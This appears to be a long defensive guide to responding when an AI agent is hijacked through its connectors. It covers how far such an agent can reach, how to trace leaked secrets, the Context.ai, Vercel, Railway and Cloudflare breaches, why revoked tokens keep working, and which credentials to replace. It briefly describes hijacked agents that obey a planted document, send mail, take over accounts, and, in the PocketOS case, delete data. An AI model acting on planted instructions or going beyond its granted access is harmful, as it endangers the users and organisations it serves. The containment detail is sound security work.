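An agent can take an action through a connector only if the grant's scopes cover it, the identity the agent acts under has permission for it, and the agent's tools offer it.

Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* explains that an application acting for a user can do only what both its granted permissions and the user's own rights allow. Even if an administrator gives an application permission to update every profile in the company, an ordinary employee can't use it to update a colleague's profile, because the employee has no right to do so. GitHub applies the same rule to the tokens that let an app act for a user.

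This rule does not apply when the application acts as itself. On GitHub, an installation token belongs to the app, so what a request made with it can reach depends only on the app's permissions. Microsoft's application permissions are similar and can cover data that no single employee could open. Responders therefore need to establish whose identity each connector uses before they calculate how far the agent could reach.

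A hijacked agent's reach also depends on its tools, as Google's MCP server for Gmail shows. In August 2026, Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed nine tools, which could search and label mail and write drafts but could not send anything. The setup nevertheless requested the gmail.compose scope, which Google defines as permission to manage drafts and send emails. A hijacked agent with only those nine tools could write a malicious draft but would need the user to send it, while a thief with the agent's token could send the email directly.

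The calculation therefore depends on whether the credential leaked:

- **Token safe:** reach = granted scopes ∩ identity's permissions ∩ tool's operations
- **Token leaked:** reach = granted scopes ∩ identity's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of the listed limits, meaning access that all of them allow. The tool's limits no longer apply after a leak because an attacker who holds a bearer token can call the service directly.

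The agent's reach can also change without anyone at the company deciding to change it. By early December, Google listed 30 tools for the same server, including ones that send, forward and delete mail and create filters. If the user had since approved the wider scopes, a responder relying on an August inventory would underestimate what the agent could do. The newer server asks the user to approve sensitive actions such as sending, but a thief who called Gmail directly would presumably not encounter that request, because it comes from the MCP server.

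A credential may be able to do more than it was created for. According to heise's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS created its token just to add and remove web domains, and complained that its hosting company, Railway, had not warned that the token could also delete stored data. Responders should look up what each credential can do, because its name may be misleading.

### Following the secrets

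An agent's reach can extend to systems it was never connected to, because the files and messages it can read may contain secrets. Responders can trace these systems in rounds:

1. List the systems that the agent could reach through its connectors.
2. Search everything it could read there for keys, passwords and tokens.
3. For each secret that still works, add the system it opens and note what the secret allows there.
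4. Search the new systems in the same way, and stop when a round adds nothing.

The list of credentials to check can grow quickly. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) estimates that a project on Vercel, a hosting platform, commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, and concludes that a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials there. That is probably too high, since many environment variables are ordinary settings, but even a tenth as many would take a small team days to check.

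Attackers can use one stolen secret to get others. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that began with a leaked key for LiteLLM, software that routes requests to AI models. Nobody had revoked the key, and attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens. They then published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stole credentials from people who installed it, which extended the attack to other organisations.

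### The calculation for the invented example

To calculate the assistant's reach, suppose also that the employee can read all 12,000 files on the drive but edit only 9,000 of them, and that the customer database covers 60,000 people. The table shows what the attacker could do through each connection.

| Connection | What the tools offer | Reach if the token is safe | Added reach if the token leaked |
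|---|---|---|---|
| **Mailbox** | Search, read, draft and send | Read 40,000 messages and send as the employee | Delete messages and create forwarding rules |
| **Drive** | Read, create and edit | Read 12,000 files and edit 9,000 | Share or delete the 9,000 |
| **Code host** | Read code and propose changes | Read 30 repositories and propose changes to them | Change the main version of the code directly |
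| **Customer database** | Look up one customer's name, email address and orders | Look up any of 60,000 customers, one at a time | Copy every record at once, including home addresses |

With the token safe, the database tool's speed limits the damage. If each lookup takes two seconds and the tool allows only one at a time, the assistant could have looked up at most 4,200 customers in 140 minutes, or 7% of them. Without a log, though, the team doesn't know which customers it looked up, so it can't tell any particular customer that their data is safe.

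Now suppose the company that supplies the broker reports a break-in in which someone copied the credentials for all four connections. The 4,200 limit no longer applies, because the thief can query the database directly. The 140-minute window no longer applies either, because the thief may have started before 09:00 and can continue after 11:20, even with the assistant switched off.

The three forgotten keys complicate both calculations. Suppose one opens a website analytics service, one lets its holder send marketing emails to customers, and one opens the company's cloud storage. These keys raise the number of reachable systems from four to seven. The cloud storage contains a script with a working password for the payroll system, which becomes the eighth. The payroll system contains no further secrets, so the search ends there.

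The storage also holds last night's backup of the customer database, with every field for all 60,000 people. If the assistant sent the storage key to the attacker, the attacker could have copied all of this data, including home addresses, despite the database tool's limits and even if the broker kept all four of its credentials safe.

If the drive's log shows that the assistant opened none of the three files, and no search result displayed a key, the team can remove the four added systems from the total. The team should also search the mailbox and the repositories for secrets, since people paste keys there too. The total of eight doesn't include accounts that send password-reset emails to the employee's mailbox. The team should list those as well, because Zenity's browser tests showed that a hijacked agent can use such emails to take over an account.

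### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

A breach disclosed in April 2026 followed a similar chain, through two companies and into the systems of a third group. Context.ai had launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents could build documents and spreadsheets and, with a user's permission, act in the user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings apparently let an employee grant that much access.

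The security company Hudson Rock traced the break-in to a Context.ai employee whose computer was infected in February 2026 with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals saved passwords and sign-in tokens. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the employee had been searching for cheats for the game Roblox. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed, but Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* treats its link to the later theft as unconfirmed.

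In March, Context.ai detected an intruder in its AWS cloud environment. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the product. It did not realise that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens from users of the suite.

One of those tokens belonged to the Vercel employee. According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker used the access gained from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and then got into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker entered an internal environment, moved through Vercel's systems, and listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. Vercel has not explained exactly how the attacker moved between its internal systems.

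Customers could mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading the value back. The attacker apparently obtained only variables without this mark. Trend Micro notes that the setting was off by default, so a developer who added a database password without turning it on left the password readable to anyone with enough internal access. Encrypting the stored values did not help, because the attacker had reached systems that could decrypt them.

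SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can't Wait* (2026) argues that the whole chain of access matters more than any single step in it. If Vercel had known about the stolen token and checked only what it gave direct access to, it would have found one employee's Google data at risk. It would have had to trace the sign-ins and secrets available from that employee's account to find that its customers were at risk too.

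Like the Drift incident, this was a breach of the company that ran the agent, and no one has reported that a planted instruction was involved.

### How the known scope changed

Context.ai first identified one affected customer. About a month later, on 19 April, it concluded from Vercel's information and further investigation that the intruder had probably taken tokens from some of the suite's users. Vercel warned in its bulletin that the compromise of Context.ai's application may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

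Context.ai should have assumed in March that every token stored in the compromised environment was exposed. Trend Micro dates the attacker's entry into the employee's Google account to the same month, so a warning might not have prevented it, but Vercel and its customers could have started investigating weeks earlier.

Vercel's estimate of how many customers were affected grew within days. On 19 April it referred to a "limited subset of customers", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*. It contacted those customers and told them to replace their credentials immediately. On 22 April, after searching for more signs of the attacker and reviewing logs of environment variable reads, Vercel reported a small number of additional compromised accounts.

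The wider review also found a small number of customer accounts with signs of compromise that appeared unrelated to the April incident and did not seem to have started on Vercel's systems. CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems* reports that Vercel and its partners had analysed nearly a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of logs. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, and its bulletin still gives no total for the affected accounts.

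Vercel gave general advice before it had a total. In its bulletin, it told customers to treat any secret not marked "sensitive" as potentially exposed, and The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through AI tool* reports that its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, urged all customers to replace their credentials. A customer who waited for a personal notice could have lost several days. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned of a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, and that the key had existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro stresses that this is a single report, not a forensic finding.

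Outside analysts also overestimated the compromise. Trend Micro initially dated its start to June 2024 and suggested that customers' secrets were exposed across the whole platform. On 21 April it corrected the start to February 2026, which cut its estimate of how long the attacker had been active from 22 months to about two. It also said the exposure was limited to teams whose access the attacker had directly compromised.

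Railway, which hosted PocketOS, narrowed its own estimate far more after an attack in October 2026. *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026) urged all users on 21 October to replace every environment variable they stored there, although early analysis suggested the attack had affected only some of them. Twenty days later, *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the attacker had obtained and decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

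Replacing everything turned out to be unnecessary for at least 98% of workspaces, but Railway could not have known that on 21 October. The attacker had taken a credential meant only for completing software builds. An internal scheduling system also accepted it, which let the attacker read other customers' build records. Railway revoked the credential on 20 October and believed it had contained the attack. It did not yet know that the attacker had also copied its source code, which made further weaknesses easier to find. Railway had to halt builds again the next morning.

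Railway could narrow its estimate because investigators used its build logs to reconstruct the requests the attacker had made with the stolen credential. This is good evidence for starting with everything the credential could reach and narrowing later. The drawback is that millions of workspaces received the same urgent advice as the 100,000.

### What an inventory misses

The calculation works only if responders know about every connection. Employees often grant access themselves, as the Vercel employee did, so there may be no purchase or approval for the security team to find. It is unclear whether Vercel had approved the use of Context.ai's suite. Context.ai was not a Vercel supplier, so checking the supplier list would not have revealed the connection.

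An administrator can find many such grants in the service that issued them. For Context.ai, Wiz recommends searching Google Workspace for the application's identifier, checking the log for every user who authorised it, and seeing whether each user's token is still active. The scope recorded with each authorisation shows which services to investigate first. Wiz gives separate searches for Okta and Microsoft Entra. Context.ai offered sign-in through both, so a company that checked only Google might have missed some users.

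Responders should check both the OAuth logs and the list of current tokens, because the log entry for the original authorisation may have expired. Trend Micro notes that many Google Workspace subscriptions keep OAuth logs for six months by default. If an employee had connected Context.ai's suite when it launched in June 2025, that entry could have disappeared well before April 2026. The token list would still show the grant if nobody had revoked it.

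A central list of agents can also give false reassurance. Google's *Manage Gemini Enterprise agents for Workspace users* explains that its management list shows only agents that an administrator added by hand. Google also offers a list of all Workspace work agents. By default, these agents can request access to all of a user's Google data. Neither list would show an API key that an employee pasted into a tool on a laptop.

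A service account belongs to software, and several agents or employees may share one. Google's domain-wide delegation feature lets an administrator allow a service account to act as other users in the organisation. If an agent holds that account's credential, a responder who checks only the mailbox of the employee using the agent may miss other mailboxes that the credential can open. HCLSoftware's *Google Services Access Control Limitation* describes an agent-building product that connected to Gmail, Calendar and Drive only through service accounts, though the company planned to let users authorise access individually. The default role in AgentCorruption was similarly broad.

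Inherited file permissions give an employee access to more files than they realise. When someone puts a file into a shared folder, everyone with access to the folder can usually open it. The employee in the invented example may have created only 1,500 of the 12,000 files on the drive and may never have seen the three that contain keys. An assistant's search for a relevant document isn't limited to the files its user remembers. The team should get the list of accessible files from the drive, because a list from the employee would leave out most of them.

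Old connections are easy to forget, especially when their credentials never expire. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes two breaches at Zeabur, a small hosting platform. After the first, in August 2026, Zeabur replaced its credentials but missed some administrator tokens unchanged since January 2024. In October, an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million records of environment variables from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur is shutting down by the end of the year.

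### When the record justifies narrowing

Responders can limit what they treat as exposed to what the agent touched, rather than everything it could reach, if they have a reliable record of its activity. That record should come from the connected service, since a hijacked agent's own report may be false, and it should cover both reads and changes. Vercel could find more affected accounts because its logs recorded reads of environment variables. A log of changes alone would have missed the theft.

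The record also needs to start before the attack, which in the invented example may have begun earlier than 09:00. A hosting company can help its customers by telling them exactly where in their logs to start looking. While investigating a breach in November 2026, Acquia told all its customers to replace their stored credentials and to check each provider's access logs from 09:59 UTC on 19 November (*Customer and Partner actions*, 2026). Such a starting time may change if the investigation finds an earlier intrusion.

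Responders also need evidence that no credential leaked, because the assistant's log will not show what a thief did with a copied token. If a broker kept the token away from the model, that is good evidence, provided nobody broke into the broker. The service's log can provide more evidence by showing that every request with that token came from the agent's usual address. For each secret the agent did read, responders have to repeat this log check in the system that the secret opens.

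A team can narrow the possible exposure one system at a time. Suppose the drive in the invented example has a complete log showing that the assistant opened 45 files that morning, none of them the three with keys. Suppose also that the mail service recorded which messages the assistant sent but not which it read. The team could cut the list of possibly exposed drive files from 12,000 to 45, plus whatever appeared in search results, and drop the four systems that the keys would have opened. It would still have to assume that the attacker could have read any of the 40,000 messages.

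## Whether revoking access stops the attacker

The security team in the invented example should cut off the assistant's access before the team has finished working out what the assistant could reach. It could stop the assistant, disconnect its connectors, revoke its grants or lock the employee's account, but an attacker with a copied token could keep working after some of these steps. Nakash (2026) points out in *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* that even a complete revocation only stops the exposure from growing.

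### What each control ends

Stopping the agent's process keeps the attacker from misdirecting that run, but it does not revoke any credential that has already leaked, and a scheduled task may start the agent again. The employee also may not control the process. Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers for up to half an hour, so closing the browser window might not stop a task in progress.

When someone disconnects a connector in the assistant's settings, the request goes to the company that runs the assistant, which then has to tell the connected service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to do this, in which the client sends the token to the authorization server, which invalidates it. If the company only deletes its own copy of the token, a thief's copy still works. The employee can check the service's own list of authorised applications.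 If the assistant is still on it, the grant probably still exists.

Revoking the OAuth grant at the service itself is safer because it doesn't depend on the company that provides the assistant, which may itself have been breached. But the employee can undo the revocation within a minute by approving the assistant again. Trelica's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* warns of this and points administrators to a Google setting that blocks an application outright.

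Disabling the application for the whole organisation also protects colleagues who use it, but everyone loses the tool. Nakash gives the example of an integration installed in 40 accounts, where revoking one grant leaves the other 39 exposed in the same way. An API key that someone gave the assistant separately may keep working, because it does not depend on the grant.

Revoking a refresh token stops the client from using it to get new access tokens. Authorization servers that follow the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues must support this, but the standard only recommends that they also support revoking access tokens. The server accepts the request only from the client that received the token, so a company's security team usually can't use this method on a hosted assistant. The server also sends the same success code for a token that was never valid as for one it has revoked, so a responder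 who pastes in the wrong string could believe the revocation worked.

Resetting the employee's password, the usual response to phishing, may not cut off an agent with an OAuth grant, because the agent doesn't use the password. According to Microsoft's list of what ends refresh tokens, those issued to a confidential client (software, such as a hosted service, that can keep a secret) survive when users change their own passwords or an administrator resets the password in the Azure portal. They end if the administrator resets it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre. A team that used the Azure portal could therefore sign the employee out but leave the agent connected. Revoking all of the user's refresh tokens ends every kind Microsoft lists.

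Google's *Identify and secure compromised accounts* tells administrators to reset the password and then revoke the user's OAuth tokens, because a reset stops only some OAuth applications. According to Google, applications that read mail stop until they receive a new token. If the employer in the invented example used Google Workspace, a password reset should end the assistant's access to the mailbox but might not end its access to the drive. Google's *Reset a user's password* also tells administrators to reset the user's sign-in cookies, which matters for an AI browser that acts through sites where the user is already signed in.

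Disabling the employee's account goes further. In an emergency, Microsoft tells administrators to disable the user, revoke the user's refresh tokens and disable the user's devices. Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a June version in which administrators clear "Account enabled", save, and then select "Revoke sessions" in the admin centre. No application tied to Entra can then get new tokens for that user. Existing access tokens may still work until they expire, by default after an hour, and Entra cannot directly end a session that another application has created. In the invented example, disabling the account would also leave the customer database exposed, because the assistant connects to it under its own identity.

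### Why a revoked token may keep working

Some access tokens are references that the service must look up with the authorization server. They stop working when the authorization server deletes its record. Other access tokens, including those Entra issues, are self-contained. They carry the user's identity, the scopes, the expiry time and the authorization server's digital signature. The service checks the signature and the time without contacting the authorization server, so it can keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

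Suppose the assistant's software gets an access token for the drive at 11:25, valid for 60 minutes, and the security team revokes the refresh token at 11:30. Nobody can then use the refresh token to get another access token, but a thief who copied the existing access token can keep downloading files until it expires at 12:25. If the broker kept the access token safe and the team has stopped the assistant, nobody can use the token during its remaining 55 minutes.

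A service can shorten the gap by asking the authorization server whether a token is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this method. Services often save the answer for a while to avoid asking on every request, but a revoked token can then keep working until the saved answer expires. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services save nothing, which increases traffic. Entra doesn't offer introspection. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the security company ERNW, Microsoft considers an extra request for every call too much overhead.

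Microsoft uses continuous access evaluation instead. Entra notifies participating services of certain events, and the services then reject tokens that have not yet expired. The events include disabling or deleting a user, changing or resetting a password, and revoking all of a user's refresh tokens. Microsoft doesn't list removing a single application's permission. To cut off access before a token expires, the team may therefore have to revoke all of the employee's sessions, which also interrupts the employee's own work.

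Microsoft warns that an event can take up to 15 minutes to reach a service. ERNW measured the delay for four services, three times for each event. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected the token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, which holds the mail, often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, which many applications use to reach Microsoft 365 data, took from a few seconds to several minutes. Three measurements per event are too few to establish a maximum delay, but they suggest a team should keep testing for several minutes before concluding that a revocation has failed.

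A bigger problem is that few services support the feature. ERNW examined readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found support in 33, or about 4.5%. It found none for Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, or for Azure Storage. Azure DevOps, where companies keep code, was among the 33. Before it added support, access could last up to an hour after someone disabled an account, according to Wong (2025), a Microsoft product manager. The feature also doesn't cover guest accounts, so a contractor's assistant may keep its access longer than an employee's.

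Even a participating service protects only the tokens whose client requested this feature, and ERNW found that Microsoft's own applications often don't request it. An attacker with a stolen refresh token that is not bound to a device can also omit the request and get an ordinary access token that these events do not revoke. The feature also lets tokens last up to 28 hours, on the assumption that events will revoke them sooner if necessary. Only 7 of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued such long tokens. Administrators can restore the usual limit of 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency in their access policy.

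CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) states that nobody can revoke Microsoft 365 access tokens. That is too pessimistic for services that receive these events, but a sensible assumption until a test shows otherwise. ERNW also cites earlier tests by Fabian Bader, in which disabling or deleting an account sometimes ended ordinary tokens early. Bader ran only one series of tests, so a responder shouldn't count on this happening.

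The table applies these arrangements to the token issued at 11:25, assuming that the team revokes all of the employee's refresh tokens at 11:30.

| How the service handles the token | When a thief's copy stops working |
|---|---|
| **Checks only the signature and expiry time** | 12:25 |
| **Asks the authorization server on every request** | 11:30 |
| **Asks, but saves each answer for five minutes** | 11:35 at the latest |
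| **Receives events, with Microsoft's longest stated delay** | 11:45 at the latest |
| **Should receive an event for a 28-hour token, but the event never arrives** | 15:25 the next day |

### Warning services run by other companies

Microsoft's system mostly connects Microsoft's own services. ERNW found no public way for another company's service to join it directly. An agent typically connects to services from several companies, so each service needs a way to receive warnings that an account or session is no longer safe.

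In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final standards for sharing security events between systems. The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems send the events, and the other two standards define the events themselves. One of these, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), specifies a "session revoked" message that identifies the session and can include when and why it ended. Other messages report a change in a credential or risk level. The standard covers "human or robotic users", so a company could use it for an agent.

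These messages help only if both companies have set up the connection and the receiving service acts on what it gets. The OpenID Foundation names Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. A further document meant to make different companies' implementations work together is not final. The working group withdrew it to make changes in September 2026, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

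Okta says its Universal Logout product can end compromised sessions across applications in seconds, but acknowledges that controlling agents across organisational boundaries remains an open problem for the industry. In 2025, a Drift customer and every other service involved would each have needed their own connection to such a system.

The draft *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a simpler method, in which a security tool sends a service one request to revoke all of a user's tokens. The service must revoke the refresh tokens and make the user sign in again, but it doesn't have to revoke access tokens. A success reply means only that the process has begun. The service may send a separate notice through the shared-signals standard when it finishes. That version expired in August 2026, so responders can't expect services to support it.

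### Agents with identities of their own

When an agent uses an employee's identity, the fastest ways to cut off its access can also lock out the employee. An agent with its own identity is easier to contain because the team can disable that identity while the employee keeps working. South describes Microsoft Entra Agent ID as one of several new products that aim to let companies discover, approve and audit agents much as they do human users. During an incident, the team could use such a product to find an agent's owner and disable the agent from one place. The product would not help with grants or keys it doesn't manage.

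Disabling an application's own identity doesn't necessarily end its access tokens at once. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August post that advertised "instant revocation" for such tokens. But according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature works only for requests to Microsoft Graph from applications that a company built for its own use and whose developers opted in. For those requests, disabling or deleting the application's identity ends its access. In the invented example, the customer database isn't part of Microsoft Graph, so the team would also have to block the assistant in the database itself or wait for its token to expire.

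Entra can also block an application automatically when its behaviour looks risky. According to Microsoft, this covers applications registered in a single organisation, but not software from other vendors or applications that serve many organisations. This limit excludes most assistants that a company buys rather than builds.

The OpenID Foundation paper that South edited distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity. Revocation ends the current session and credentials, but the agent may keep its registration and trust relationships with other systems, which someone could later use to give it access again. Removal, which South calls de-provisioning, means deleting the identity, telling connected services to take it off their access lists, and transferring or shutting down whatever the agent owned. South points to a draft extension of SCIM, a standard for creating and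 removing accounts across many services, that would let companies manage agents this way.

South favours permanent removal when a company suspects that an agent's identity is compromised. Removal makes sense if an attacker created the identity or can still control it, but it is a poor first step for an assistant that obeyed one bad document. Disabling the identity stops it from getting new tokens, is easier to reverse than deletion, and keeps the record that investigators need to match log entries to the agent. The team can delete the identity later if nobody intends to use the agent again.

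Agents that pass work to other agents are harder to cut off. The assistant might give a research agent a read-only token to search the drive. If the assistant gets that token from the authorization server, the server has a record of it and can revoke it. But South names two newer formats, Biscuits and Macaroons, that let an agent make a more limited copy of its own token without contacting any server. With these, revoking the assistant's access doesn't reliably cut off the research agent or any agent it has called in turn.

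South considers this largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many operations each credential allows. A token that allows 20 file reads can expose at most 20 files, even if it is revoked late. Until such limits are common, responders should check which other agents the hijacked agent called and revoke their access separately.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate key for each service, stored in secure hardware so that it can't be copied. Access tokens would work only with that key, so a stolen token alone would be useless. Revoking access in the company's identity system would destroy the keys. An agent could pass on only narrower permissions than its own. Ganesan has not built a full implementation. A misdirected agent could still misuse the services it is allowed to use, although the design would require human approval for high-risk actions.

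### An order of actions and how to check each one

Nakash would revoke the credential first, disable the whole integration if that isn't enough, and suspend the underlying account only if the company can afford to lock it. Nakash warns that responders often make the mistake of suspending the account first. In the invented example, the team could proceed in this order:

| Step | Action | How to check it |
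|---|---|---|
| **1** | Stop the assistant and its scheduled tasks | The services log no new requests from it |
| **2** | Save the grants, scopes and recent activity | The saved copy opens and includes all four connections |
| **3** | Revoke the three OAuth grants and disable the assistant's identity for the database | The old refresh tokens can't obtain access tokens, and a read with each old access token fails |
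| **4** | Block the application for the organisation | A test account cannot approve it |
| **5** | Revoke the employee's sessions and reset the password, if the attacker may have reached the account | A browser that was signed in has to sign in again |
| **6** | Remove any access the assistant gave the attacker | An outside account can't open the shared files, and no unknown forwarding rules or users remain |
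| **7** | Watch the logs until every old access token has expired | No request with an old token succeeds |

The team should save the details before revoking access, because a service may drop a revoked grant from its list, and the scopes in that list show what the assistant could access. This should take a minute or two. If data is leaving at that moment, the team should revoke first and recover what it can from the logs. Nakash accepts a delay to preserve evidence only when the person in charge explicitly approves it, sets a time limit and has no other way to save the evidence.

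A failed test call proves little unless the same call worked before. The team should choose a harmless request that the assistant completed shortly before the revocation, such as reading one file's name, and resend it with the old token. A call through the assistant may fail simply because the assistant is off or the broker is withholding the token, so the team should send the request directly to the service. The broker's operator may have to run the test, since nobody else should have the token.

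The team should also run the test from the assistant's usual network address, because an address restriction could block a call from anywhere else even if the token is still valid. If the call still succeeds, the team should repeat it about every minute. In Entra, the team can check the sign-in log to see whether the token supports continuous access evaluation. If it does, they can expect a result within minutes rather than having to wait for the token to expire.

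Stopping the assistant first also makes the logs easier to read. The assistant should make no requests after 11:20, so any later use of its tokens, apart from the team's own tests, would be strong evidence that someone else has stolen a copy. That evidence is hard to get while the assistant and a thief are both active.

These steps revoke only the assistant's own access, so they don't disable the three forgotten keys on the drive. If the assistant may have leaked one, the team has to replace it separately.

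### Full revocation or a pause

Pausing one session is quick and easy to reverse, and the employee loses only the current task. Full revocation takes longer because the team has to visit several services, and afterwards someone has to approve every connection again. Disabling the employee's account can cause further delay because, according to Microsoft, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise a re-enabled account, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes.

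If the team revokes everything and no token has leaked, the employee loses some hours of the assistant's help, but if it only pauses the session and a thief has a refresh token, the thief can keep getting new access tokens. Microsoft gives most refresh tokens a default life of 90 days and issues a new one at each use, so the thief could keep access for months. Microsoft's refresh tokens also aren't tied to one service, so a thief who could use the assistant's token might get into every Microsoft service the assistant had permission to use.

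For a single employee's assistant, this difference usually justifies full revocation, because the earlier calculation required only a little more than a 1% chance of preventing $200,000 of damage. Disconnecting an agent that answers thousands of customers might cost $50,000, which would raise that threshold to 25%. If a team finds no sign of a break-in at its broker and confirms from its logs that every token was used only from the agent's usual address, it could reasonably judge that chance to be below 25% and pause the agent instead.

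A broker can make the pause safer. If it stops adding credentials to the agent's requests, the agent loses access in every session at once, including any the team has not noticed, and the operator can restore access just as quickly. This doesn't stop a thief who already has a copy of a token. In the invented example, the team could have the broker withhold credentials at 11:20, then check the services' logs for signs of theft until 11:40. If the team found any, or if a service couldn't produce its log in time, it would revoke the grants.

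## Which secrets have to be replaced

The three forgotten keys on the drive will still work after the team revokes the assistant's access, and so may other secrets, such as a password in one of the 40,000 messages or an API key in the assistant's own settings. The chance that the attacker learned a secret depends largely on where it was, so neither of two simple rules suits every secret. One is to replace every secret the assistant could reach, which follows from thinking of it as a compromised account. The other, favored by people who think of the assistant as deceived, is to replace a secret only if there is evidence that the attacker took it.

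| Where the secret was | Replace it? | When | What would justify leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the agent's own environment** | Yes | Within the first hour | None of the agent's tools could run code or read local files, and no suspect tool ran there |
| **With a broker, hidden from the model** | Only if there are signs of a leak | At once if the broker's operator reports a break-in | The operator finds no break-in, and the broker's log matches the service's |
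| **In files, mail or tickets the agent could reach** | Yes, if the agent saw it or nobody can tell | As soon as a search finds it, starting with the most powerful | A complete log shows that the agent never opened it or saw it in search results |
| **Created during the incident** | Remove it | Before issuing any replacements | A person with a good reason for creating it confirms that they did |

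### Keys in the agent's own environment

Any program that an agent starts can usually read the agent's environment variables and any file its user account can open. Reading a variable normally leaves no log entry, so a team can rarely show that a hijacked agent did not read a key. If the agent could run code or open local files, the team should replace every key in those variables and files. An assistant that can only search mail cannot read environment variables, even if the software around it uses them.

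Two large thefts suggest how many keys this can involve. In 2025, thieves used malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, to take 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. According to Ganesan, the malicious code searched for secrets using AI tools already on those machines. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, analysed what a later attack called Shai-Hulud 2 had collected. Its report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), lists 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of those secrets still worked.

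Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell settings, build files and tool caches. Deleting a key from the agent's configuration file might leave seven copies. Disabling the key at the service that issued it makes every copy useless, but also breaks any program that still depends on it.

Keys of this kind are common in agent tools, though estimates vary. Astrix got its 53% figure by having a language model read the README files of 5,205 MCP server projects, but the model could not identify the credential type in 26.4% of cases. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 internet-facing servers and found 380 without OAuth, but some of those required no credential. The 29% figure from the study of live remote servers is probably the best estimate for servers in use. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files published on GitHub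 and confirmed that 2,117 worked.

Some servers don't require a sign-in, so they have no key to replace. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* describes an internal customer-records server that let anyone who could connect query more than 5,000 records. The owner of such a server has to close it or add a sign-in.

### Credentials held by a broker

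For OAuth connections, the argument over whether to replace a broker's credentials matters little in practice, because if the team revokes the grants, the broker gets new tokens when the user reconnects. The argument still matters for API keys and other static secrets, which someone has to change by hand.

Even with a broker, a key can leak in other ways. Kenney and colleagues did not test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address, or whether an attacker could capture an OAuth token while the broker renews it. They also did not verify how the vault stores tokens or whether its audit log is complete. Before leaving a static key in place, the team should compare the broker's log with the connected service's. If the service received a request that the broker never sent, someone else probably has the key.

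Sometimes a vendor holds the credentials on systems the deployer can't inspect. Okta's *Threat Research* describes how customers connect Microsoft's Security Copilot to other security products by supplying passwords, API keys or OAuth client credentials, which Microsoft stores on its own servers. If such a vendor reports a break-in, its customers should replace every credential they gave it, even if their own agents did nothing wrong.

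A poisoned tool is another exception. If the broker sent a credential to the malicious server running the tool, the attacker has that credential even though the model never received it.

### Keys in files, mail and tickets

People often paste keys into messages while fixing an urgent problem. In GitGuardian's data on companies' internal leaks, 28% of incidents occurred only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, and 4% appeared in both these tools and code. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the leaks found only in these tools as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. A team that searches only its code repositories would miss many of the secrets that a workplace assistant can read.

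Cloudflare, a network and security company, had to do such a search after the Drift thefts. According to Cloudflare (2025), the thief copied the text of its customer support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Some customers had put secrets in their cases, though Cloudflare never asked them to. Its staff wrote tools that looked for known token formats and random-looking strings, and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text.

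Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens, although it had seen no suspicious activity with any of them. This was the right decision, because the thief had the text and could have tried them at any time. A lack of misuse so far is weak evidence that a key is safe, much weaker than a log showing that nobody read it.

Cloudflare established from its logs that the thief had taken the text of the support cases but no attachments, so it did not have to treat every key in an attachment as stolen. It could replace only the tokens it had issued, but a case might also contain a customer's password for another company's service, so Cloudflare told customers to treat anything they had shared in a case as compromised.

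Besides replacing the 104 tokens, Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce system, gave each one new secrets before reconnecting it, and replaced credentials for its other internet services as a precaution. Much of that may have been unnecessary, but Cloudflare began before it knew everything the stolen text contained. It finished replacing the 104 tokens by 29 August, twelve days after the theft. The delay was partly because the vendors had been slow to notify it.

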